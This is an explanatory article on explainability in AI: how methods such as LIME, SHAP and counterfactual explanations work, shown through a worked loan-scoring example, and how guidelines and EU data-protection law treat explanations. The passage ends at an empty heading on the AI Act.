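# Explainability in AI guidelines and law: what it is expected to achieve and whether it should be required

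## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of how a system works or why it produced an output. Research on it dates back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s. MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Most current systems learn from data. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit past examples, and nobody decides what any single weight stands for. Guidelines and policy documents still often ask for explanations, and so do some laws. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) observes that they assume explanation helps to make AI trustworthy, fair and justified. Whether that assumption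 holds, and whether the law should require explanations, depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model and approves those that reach 50 points. It refuses an applicant who scores 20, and the applicant asks why. The bank could give the model's formula. It could say that income and debt both lowered the score, debt more than income. It could say that the same applicant with an average amount of debt would have got the loan. Or it could say that the model predicts missed repayments well, and that lending to people likely to miss them would be irresponsible. All four replies could be true, but a person who wanted one of them might find the others irrelevant.

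Researchers have not agreed on which of these count as explanations. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys of the field, and found no agreed meaning for "explainability" or "interpretability". They propose that explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a particular need. On that view, the same account can explain a decision to one person and be useless to another.

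### Models, outputs and reasons

The bank's formula explains the whole model, while the remark about average debt explains one output. Computer scientists call these global and local explanations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes requests for explainable AI as requests for one or the other. Neither can replace the other. Debt may decide the outcome for this applicant but hardly matter for someone with a very high income, so an accurate local explanation can mislead anyone who generalises from it.

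How the bank gets its explanation also matters. An interpretable model is simple enough that a trained person can follow how inputs lead to the output. One example is a table of points for income and debt that a loan officer can add up. Under a strict test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. No type of model is guaranteed to pass, because a linear formula with a great many variables, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

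When a model fails the test, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the developer has built the model. Such an explanation can be clear and persuasive but have low faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. A readable points table is its own explanation, so it cannot be unfaithful, which is a large part of the case for requiring such models. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, add that recipients may be unable to tell whether an explanation came from the decision process itself or from an outside reconstruction of it.

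Explanation is one part of transparency, which more broadly means disclosing facts about a system, such as its use, data, purpose and test results. A bank could publish its training data and error rates without telling a rejected applicant why the application failed. Computer scientists often use "transparent" more narrowly, to describe a model that people can read.

A justification, unlike an explanation, gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a system, is acceptable by legal, moral or professional standards. If the model took 15 points off for the applicant's religion, saying so would fully explain the lost points but not justify them. Mattioli and colleagues hold that people can also justify using a tool without being able to explain how it works. That is easy to accept for a weather forecast, but one of the disagreements about the law is whether such a justification is enough for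 a decision against a named person.

### Who is asking

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term (2022)* gives an example of how people need different explanations of the same AI output. When an AI system reads an X-ray, the radiologist wants to know which visual features mattered, other physicians want the interpretation, and the developer wants the weights and activations inside the network.

Developers mostly want explanations to help them find faults. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed some of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that led to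 the output, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Explanations used for this purpose can be rough, as long as they expose the fault.

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system (the bank, in the loan case), while the provider is the one that built it. The deployer's staff need appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A loan officer therefore wants signs that a particular score may be wrong. One person's needs can also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI) (2021)* describes a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and its reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient.

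Auditors and regulators have less use for an explanation of a single refusal, because checking compliance takes documentation that covers many decisions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI (2025)* warns that the formality these readers expect may conflict with the simplicity that end-users want.

That leaves the decision subject, the person the bank is deciding about. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things an explanation might do for this person: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong to have it reversed, while recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. The two can require different information. If the bank has recorded somebody else's debt under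 the applicant's name, advice to earn more would not reveal the mistake, but the debt figure that went into the model would.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI (2025)* draws on interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times and needed both global and local explanations. A bank that gives everyone the same explanation will probably serve some people badly.

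### How three common methods work

Suppose the bank's model has only two inputs, income and debt, and the bank can run it on invented applications as well as real ones. The bank runs the model on all four combinations of the applicant's own income and debt and an average applicant's.

| Income | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 60 | Approved |
| Applicant's | Average | 50 | Approved |
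| Average | Applicant's | 45 | Refused |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 20 | Refused |

**LIME.** Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the wolves and huskies, builds a local surrogate: a simple model that imitates the original near one case. The procedure first rewrites the case as a set of components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text. It makes many altered copies by switching components off at random, runs the original model on each copy and records the outputs. Copies that resemble the original case get more weight. The procedure then fits a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a weighted sum of a few components. In symbols, it chooses

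$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, π<sub>x</sub> is the weighting by closeness to the case *x*, *L* measures the mismatch between *g* and *f* under that weighting, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of the winning formula are a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output.

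A simplified version of the method can be applied to the loan example. Here 1 stands for the applicant's own figure and 0 for the average one, and only the applicant's case and the two cases that differ from it in a single input are given weight. The formula 75 − 25 × income − 30 × debt fits those three scores exactly, but it is wrong further from the applicant, giving the average applicant 75 points instead of 60. The coefficients also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. With equal weight on all four cases, they become −17.5 for income and −22.5 for debt.

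**SHAP.** SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's, 20 − 60 = −40. Start from the average applicant, switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's own figures, and note how far the score moves at each switch. The movement may depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders:

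$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs already switched, and *v*(*S*) is the score at that stage. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*. Two inputs allow two orders, so each counts for half. With income first, the score falls from 60 to 50 and then, when debt follows, to 20. With debt first, it falls from 60 to 45 and then to 20. The shares are therefore

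- income: ½(50 − 60) + ½(20 − 45) = ½(−10) + ½(−25) = −17.5
- debt: ½(45 − 60) + ½(20 − 50) = ½(−15) + ½(−30) = −22.5

and they add up to −40, as they should. On their own, the applicant's income and debt would cost 10 and 15 points. Together they cost 40. The additional 15 points come from the combination, and the Shapley rule splits them equally.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one share per input, only this rule has three properties. The shares account for the whole output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These properties guarantee that the shares are assigned consistently, but they do not establish that income caused 17.5 points of the shortfall.

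Comparing the applicant with one average applicant is a shortcut. The full definition averages the model's score over the possible values of the inputs not yet switched. The two methods give the same answer only under assumptions such as a linear model, and this bank's model is not linear, so standard software might return different shares. An exact calculation also has to consider 2<sup>d−1</sup> sets of other inputs for each of *d* inputs, which is more than half a million sets per input when *d* is 20, so programs usually estimate the shares from samples.

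**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. In the example that Wachter and colleagues use, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer. To find such statements, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case *x′* that gets the desired output *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real case *x*:

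$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises a wrong output and the second, *d*, penalises distance. The program raises λ until the output is near enough to the target. Somebody has to choose how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the absolute values. This tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs. Careless choices give strange results. In their test on law-school data, the first search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1.

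For the loan, the table already contains a counterfactual. If only the applicant's debt had been average, the score would have risen to 50 and the bank would have approved the loan. If only income had been average, the score would have risen to 45 and the bank would still have refused. A full search would also try partial changes to both. The applicant could not have worked this out from the Shapley shares, because adding debt's 22.5 points back to the score of 20 gives 42.5, which suggests another refusal, although the model gives 50. However, the counterfactual about debt doesn't show that low income also lowered the score.

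**Written self-explanations.** A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write reasons for its answer. If the bank used one, the refusal might come with a sentence about high debt relative to income. This explanation is just more model output, whereas LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search calculate an explanation from the model's outputs on altered inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model generates a self-explanation through the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process, so the explanation may be highly plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

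A model's explanation of its own answer can still carry information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations from 18 models helped other models predict the explaining model's answers in similar cases, and helped more than explanations from outside models did, though 5 to 15 per cent of the self-explanations were highly misleading. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has no access at all to its own workings. It does not make any single self-explanation reliable, because nothing in how the model produces it ensures that the stated reasons match the computation.

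### Many explanations, and no complete one that people can follow

The refused loan now has several explanations: −25 and −30 from a narrow surrogate, −17.5 and −22.5 from the Shapley rule, and the statement about average debt. All are accurate, but they differ because each makes a different comparison. Mattioli and colleagues regard this as normal, and Sheh and Monteath liken it to the infinite number of functions that pass through a single data point. A lender can therefore pick whichever accurate explanation suits it.

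An explanation can also depend on chance. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused credit application. The model's score was the same both times, but one run listed credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors, while the other listed savings, checking account status and credit history. This can happen because SHAP fills in missing inputs using a random sample of other applicants, and a new sample can produce a different ranking. An applicant who received only one of these lists would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

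With two inputs and a short formula, the bank could avoid choosing by disclosing everything. This doesn't work for more complex models. Wachter and colleagues built a neural network with just three inputs and 40 internal units, which is tiny by current standards, but it had 941 weights, and nobody could follow a complete printout of them. Mattioli and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between completeness and understandability, since an account of a complex model that people can understand has to leave something out.

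Mathematical results support this. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) also considers performance, and proves that four things cannot hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. Apart from small terms, a measure of the model's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least the complexity of the environment. A model that predicts well in a complex environment therefore has to contain much of that complexity, and a complete explanation has to repeat it. The result treats shorter explanations as easier to interpret, which is reasonable because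 people can read and remember only so much.

The proof concerns explanations that reproduce a model's behaviour on every input. A narrower statement, such as "With average debt, this application would have scored 50", can be both short and exactly true, though it doesn't show how the next applicant would be scored. Suzuki and Wang conclude that rules for AI should assume explanations will be incomplete and ask for the parts that matter in each use of AI. For the refused applicant, those parts might be the debt figure the bank used and the change that would have reversed the result. An auditor would more likely want to know how scores vary across thousands of applicants.

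## What guidelines expect explainability to achieve

Most of the policy documents that ask for explainable AI are voluntary principles, guidance and technical standards from governments, international organisations and standards bodies. Some have nevertheless influenced legislation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, drew partly on guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. The documents differ over what needs explaining, who should receive the explanation and what it should achieve.

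### From military research to public principles

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up the first research programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), states the goal of helping end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA used "end users" to mean people who depend on a system's output to do their work, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm picked out certain activity for investigation. The explanations were not intended for the people under investigation. In the loan case, DARPA's user would be the loan officer, not the applicant.

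This user was to learn the reasons for individual decisions, the system's general strengths and weaknesses, and roughly how it would behave in future. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) adds that the system should convey how uncertain it is. The document describes the user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning, and says that developers do not need to tailor explanations to the user's level of expertise.

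DARPA treated explainability as an unsolved problem. It saw an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and planned to fund several ways of easing it. Researchers could modify deep neural networks to learn features people can understand, build interpretable models, or approximate a black-box model from outside, as LIME does. DARPA allowed 18 months for demonstrations and 30 months for comparative tests on common problems. Its aim that users trust systems "appropriately" also set a demanding standard, because an explanation that led users to trust a bad system would count as a failure.

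Three years later the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for a much wider audience, and called its principle "explicability". *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) describes the principle as covering a system's capabilities, purpose and decisions. A bank would therefore have to explain what its model can predict, why it uses the model for lending, and why a particular applicant scored 20. The explanation should suit the recipient's expertise, whether they are a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The need for an explanation depends on how much harm the system could do, and the group accepted indirect measures where no direct account of the system is available.

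The expert group wanted explicability to let people understand and challenge decisions, and to create and maintain users' trust. The second aim is looser than DARPA's, since a company can create trust in a system that doesn't deserve it.

### How the OECD changed its wording

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and leaders of the G20 economies welcomed principles drawn from it a month after its adoption. It asks everyone with an active role in an AI system's life, including deployers, to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". The OECD revised the text in May 2024, and the revised version is the current one. Both versions also ask organisations to tell people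 when they are dealing with an AI system. They differ on what else people should receive:

| Purpose of the information | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding of AI systems | No particular content | Includes capabilities and limitations |
| Understanding an output | No particular content | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
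| Challenging an output | Plain information on the factors and the logic behind it | Information that makes a challenge possible, with no particular content |

The OECD describes this revision as clarifying what information organisations should provide. The revision does this for people who want to understand an output, and it extends the principle to content from generative AI, but it is less specific than the 2019 text about people who want to challenge an output. The 2019 text tied a refused applicant's right to challenge the decision to the factors and logic behind it. The revision moves the factors and logic to the line about understanding, and the bank needs to supply them only where that is feasible and useful.

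The line about challenges has no such exception, but it lets the bank decide what information would make a challenge possible. A copy of the debt figure in the applicant's file might be enough. That would expose a wrong figure but would not help an applicant who thinks the model gives debt too much weight.

The revised text also gives no test of feasibility. A bank with a simple points table can easily disclose its logic, and even one with a large neural network can produce a post-hoc explanation of any refusal, so in one sense an explanation is always feasible. But a post-hoc explanation may be only a rough approximation of the model, and the OECD does not specify how faithful an explanation must be to satisfy the principle.

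### Guidance and technical standards

Guidance for organisations goes into more detail. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and managers. On one of its pages, *The principles to follow*, the ICO tells organisations to fit their governance of explainability to "the particular circumstances and needs of each decision recipient", meaning the person the decision affects. A bank following this guidance would consider what each applicant needs, whereas DARPA had asked for explanations that one kind of expert could use.

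The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also wrote for the public in its non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Under the heading "Notice and Explanation", it called for explanations that are "clear, timely, understandable, and accessible" and that suit their purpose, their audience and the level of risk.

Other US documents have treated explainability mainly as a research subject or as one aid to managing risk. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the President and Congress, mentioned it only among areas for research and development. In 2020 the White House budget office told federal agencies that AI systems should be trustworthy and auditable, but it proposed impact analysis, public consultation and risk assessment as the means, none of which requires an agency to explain individual decisions.

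The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done the most detailed work on what a good explanation requires. In 2021 it published a report on the psychology of explanation and another that sets out four principles: a system should give explanations, the explanations should be meaningful to their recipients, they should accurately reflect the system's process, and the system should recognise the limits of its knowledge. The accuracy principle requires faithfulness, which most guidelines leave unstated. For a complex model, this can conflict with the requirement that explanations be meaningful to their recipients.

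NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* followed in January 2023. It lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and notes that interpretability may conflict with accuracy or privacy. Nannini and colleagues find that it kept little of the earlier research. The framework includes explainability among the things an organisation should measure and refers readers to the two reports, but it does not describe methods of explanation or set requirements for particular users and settings. A company looking for practical instructions would have to go back to the reports and work out its own.

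Technical standards could fill this gap. The main international body developing them is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its 2020 report on trustworthiness describes explainability as a way to reduce a system's vulnerabilities and surveys the available methods. As of February 2023, according to Nannini and colleagues, the committee was drafting a specification of explanation methods for different audiences and a list of the information that transparency should cover. At that time, one group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was writing a guide to explainable AI, and another was writing a standard for deciding whether a system counts as explainable.

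These documents are voluntary, but in the EU some standards can have legal effect. When the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. European standards bodies may adopt ISO/IEC standards for this purpose. A standards committee's definition of an adequate explanation could therefore matter more to a software company than the broad principle in a government's guidelines.

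### What reviews of the guidelines found

Nannini and colleagues have made the fullest comparison of these texts. They compared how documents issued by the EU, the US and the UK since 2018 treated explainability, then checked the results against research. Their list of communications, reports and regulations has 32 entries, and a second list covers standards. They conclude that policies often rest on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations" and put innovation and risk management ahead of giving people explanations they can use.

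Some of this coarseness comes from unclear definitions. Many documents refer to "end-users" without making clear whether they mean users of the AI system or users of the explanation. In the loan case, the loan officer uses the system, but the applicant, the developer and an auditor could also use the explanation. Their needs differ, so a bank could satisfy such a guideline with an explanation that is no use to the applicant.

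The documents also contain little about feasibility. Nannini and colleagues argue that a developer cannot simply add "explainability" to a system, because each method works only for certain kinds of data, tasks and models. Most research focuses on deep learning, although many organisations still rely on older kinds of model. It also focuses on technical explanations of outputs, whereas the explanations expected in policy documents also cover a system's purpose and capabilities. Existing methods are often inconsistent or match the model poorly. The OECD's revision the following year mentions feasibility only as a condition on the duty, with no guidance on which explanations are feasible for which systems.

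Usability receives similarly little attention. A person may lack the knowledge to understand an explanation, or may accept it because it fits what they already believed. Nannini and colleagues also warn that vague requirements leave providers free to choose the easiest solution. A company might describe the flattering parts of its system and omit anything that would help a person improve their position. Nannini and colleagues recommend that policymakers define their terms, say whom an explanation is for, and write rules specific enough to enforce but able to change as research advances. They add that general-purpose AI models may be exceptionally hard to interpret.

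These findings are qualitative, so "often" does not correspond to a specific share of the 32 documents. Several of the documents were also still drafts at the time. The criticism fits the broad strategy papers best. It fits less well with the UK guidance, which gives separate advice to three groups of staff and tells them to consider each recipient of an explanation. Nannini and colleagues themselves call the UK guidance the first comprehensive technical report from a government on explaining AI, but they object that nobody has turned its advice into enforceable requirements.

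In a more recent study, *AI Transparency*, Sebastião and Dias (2025) examined the wider concept of transparency in four documents: China's 2017 AI development plan, the OECD's 2019 text, the US Blueprint and the EU's AI Act. They searched each one for "transparency", "accountability", "responsibility" and related words, and classified the passages they found. They asked whether each document calls for disclosure of events (particular data, results or effects) or of the process that produces them. They also asked whether it relies on "soft" accountability, where organisations answer for their conduct, or "hard" accountability, where someone can impose penalties or compensation.

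Sebastião and Dias found more emphasis on events than on how systems work, and more on soft accountability than on hard accountability. China's plan sets no explainability requirements. Only the AI Act, the one binding law among the four documents, clearly assigns transparency duties to particular parties. The OECD addresses "AI actors" in general, which in the loan case would include both the company that built the model and the bank that uses it. If each expects the other to explain the refusal, the applicant may get no explanation. Sebastião and Dias propose an international framework with mandatory technical standards and enforcement powers, though they expect rivalry between states to make it hard to achieve.

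The study covers only four documents, and a law can be expected to contain firmer duties than a set of principles. The search terms did not include "explain" or "explainability", so the study is a better guide to transparency in general than to explanation. Sebastião and Dias also meant to classify whether each document calls for reliable information or could be satisfied by disclosure in name only, but they dropped this question, partly because they could not code it consistently. It may be the most important question for the refused applicant, since a letter can list factors in plain language and still misdescribe the model.

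### Three claims about what explanations do

The trust, fairness and justified decisions that guidelines expect from explanation each depend on a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

*What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, makes the claim about trust. It suggests that slightly lower accuracy may be acceptable in high-stakes fields if simplicity "significantly increases the comprehensibility and trustworthiness of an AI system's decisions". Comprehensibility and trustworthiness are different, however. If a bank printed Shapley shares on every refusal letter, its model would predict missed repayments no better or worse than before. The explanation can help only if somebody uses it, for instance to find a fault or to decide when to ignore the model.

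Mattioli and colleagues cite two conditions under which explanation could support trust: the user understands how the model really reasons, and that reasoning matches what the user considers acceptable. An unfaithful explanation can seem to meet both. For example, a loan officer who expects debt to matter will find "high debt" convincing even if the model relied on something else. Guidelines therefore have to assume that people who see explanations follow correct advice more often, and incorrect advice less often, than people who see the advice alone. This would be false if explanations only made people more willing to follow any recommendation.

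Explainability is also expected to promote fairness. The underlying claim is that explanations let somebody discover and correct unfair treatment that would otherwise stay hidden. An early example is the European Commission's 2018 strategy on AI, which Nannini and colleagues report mentions explainability in connection with "mitigating bias and other risks". The OECD is more cautious, listing fairness and explainability as separate principles and describing them only as complementary.

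This is plausible when the unfairness comes from an input that the explanation names. If the bank's model took points off for religion, a faithful list of factors would expose it. But if it used postcodes that closely track religion, the list would show only a postcode, and the applicant might see nothing wrong. Mattioli and colleagues accept that explanations can in principle reveal direct discrimination, or why a model performs worse for some groups. They add that much of what makes a system unfair comes from elsewhere, such as who defined the problem and where the data came from. They also warn of "fairwashing", in which an organisation uses a selective explanation to make an unfair model look fair. The claim would be false if people could not tell the explanations of unfair models from those of fair ones.

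The link with justification is clearest in a text from the Alan Turing Institute on transparency as a principle of AI ethics. It gives transparency two meanings, one of which is the quality of a process that "can be clearly justified and explained because it is open to inspection". This assumes that a process can be justified if it is open to inspection, but inspection may show that the process is indefensible and so help people to reject it. The Institute's fuller account is more careful, since it treats the ability to know why a model performed as it did and the justifiability of its design and outcome as separate parts of transparency.

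The more defensible version of the claim is that an explanation enables people to judge whether a decision is acceptable and to challenge it if it is not. Both the EU expert group and the OECD link transparency to the ability to challenge decisions. The claim would be false if people who received accurate explanations were no better at recognising wrongful decisions, or if they recognised them but could not get anyone to reconsider. Organisations have a motive to treat the explanation as the justification, but an applicant who learns from a letter that debt lowered their score by 22.5 points still does not know whether debt should count for so much.

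## Where the law requires an explanation, and of what

Binding law gives the refused loan applicant more than the guidelines do, but how much more depends on where the applicant lives and often on whether a person had any real part in the decision. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whatever method they used to decide. The European Union first addressed the subject through data protection law, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether EU law contained a right to an explanation.

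### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention explanation.

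The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which lists it among the safeguards for such decisions and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves. The binding requirements in Articles 13, 14 and 15 are that an organisation making such decisions must say that it does so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

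Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), concluded that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only a general account of how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. The European Parliament had proposed putting explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it in the non-binding recital. Articles 13 and 14 also require the organisation to inform people when it obtains their data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues thought it should mean the same thing.

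In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining its individual decisions. If a system always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full enough description of it also explains each decision. This is plainly true of a points table, but such a description is much less helpful when the model is a neural network.

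If Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right, a bank could send every refused applicant the same paragraph about how it uses income and debt. Some national courts required little more than that. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights of the factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

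### How the EU's highest court answered

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, a woman who was refused a loan because of SCHUFA's information asked how it had worked out her score. The agency gave a general description of the data it used but said the rest was secret.

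SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. If the CJEU had agreed, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the agency would have had no duty to explain an automated decision and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore binds the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The ruling does not cover cases where a loan officer treats the score as one piece of evidence among several and often departs from it.

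The Court considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given CK meaningful information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the court asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

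The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and the result it produced for them. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's argument, was that people cannot properly contest a decision or give their view of it if they do not understand the reasons for it. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the process used, and the organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

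The Court also held that sending the person a complex formula or describing every step of the process is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the statement about average debt in the loan example. Shapley shares fit the Court's suggestion less well.

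The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it disclosed, it had to explain how it reached the real one. A post-hoc explanation that sounds convincing but misdescribes the model would therefore not be enough. However, the Court did not decide how accurate approximations such as LIME must be, or whether one counterfactual is enough when several are true.

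The judgment also did not give CK the means to check the explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that she receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have given her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the result. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal as a minimum. People have a separate right under Article 15 to see their own data and check that it is correct, which would let an applicant discover that somebody else's debt had been recorded in their file. Checking that the bank described its model correctly may require other people's data or commercial secrets, and the Court gave that task to public authorities.

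### Who decides what is a secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its formula was a trade secret and that it therefore owed CK no further disclosure.

The CJEU held that an organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court if it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and may order full or partial disclosure to the person concerned. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because it fixes the outcome before anyone has weighed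 the interests. According to the GDPR's recitals, these conflicts should not end with the person receiving no information.

Secrecy can therefore limit the detail of an explanation, but it cannot remove the duty to give one. For example, an authority could examine the formula and confirm that the bank's account of it is true without disclosing it. This protects applicants only if an authority or court takes up the case. CK got the CJEU's answer more than five years after winning her ruling in Austria.

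### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority enforced Article 22 by fining Uber €824,990,000. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, described the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR. The authority had jurisdiction because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation came from complaints by 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022.

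Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings. The drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because, in the words of *Automated decisions* (2026) from the French regulator CNIL, there was a "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about automated decision-making. Uber says its policies include human review and has appealed. No court has given a final decision yet.

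The fine shows that regulators will act on a large scale against automated decisions about people's livelihoods. It is much less informative about explanations, because the violations were unlawful decisions (Article 22) and inadequate notice (Article 13). The Dutch authority did not have to judge whether Uber's explanation to a particular driver was good enough.

### Deployers and decision subjects in the AI Act

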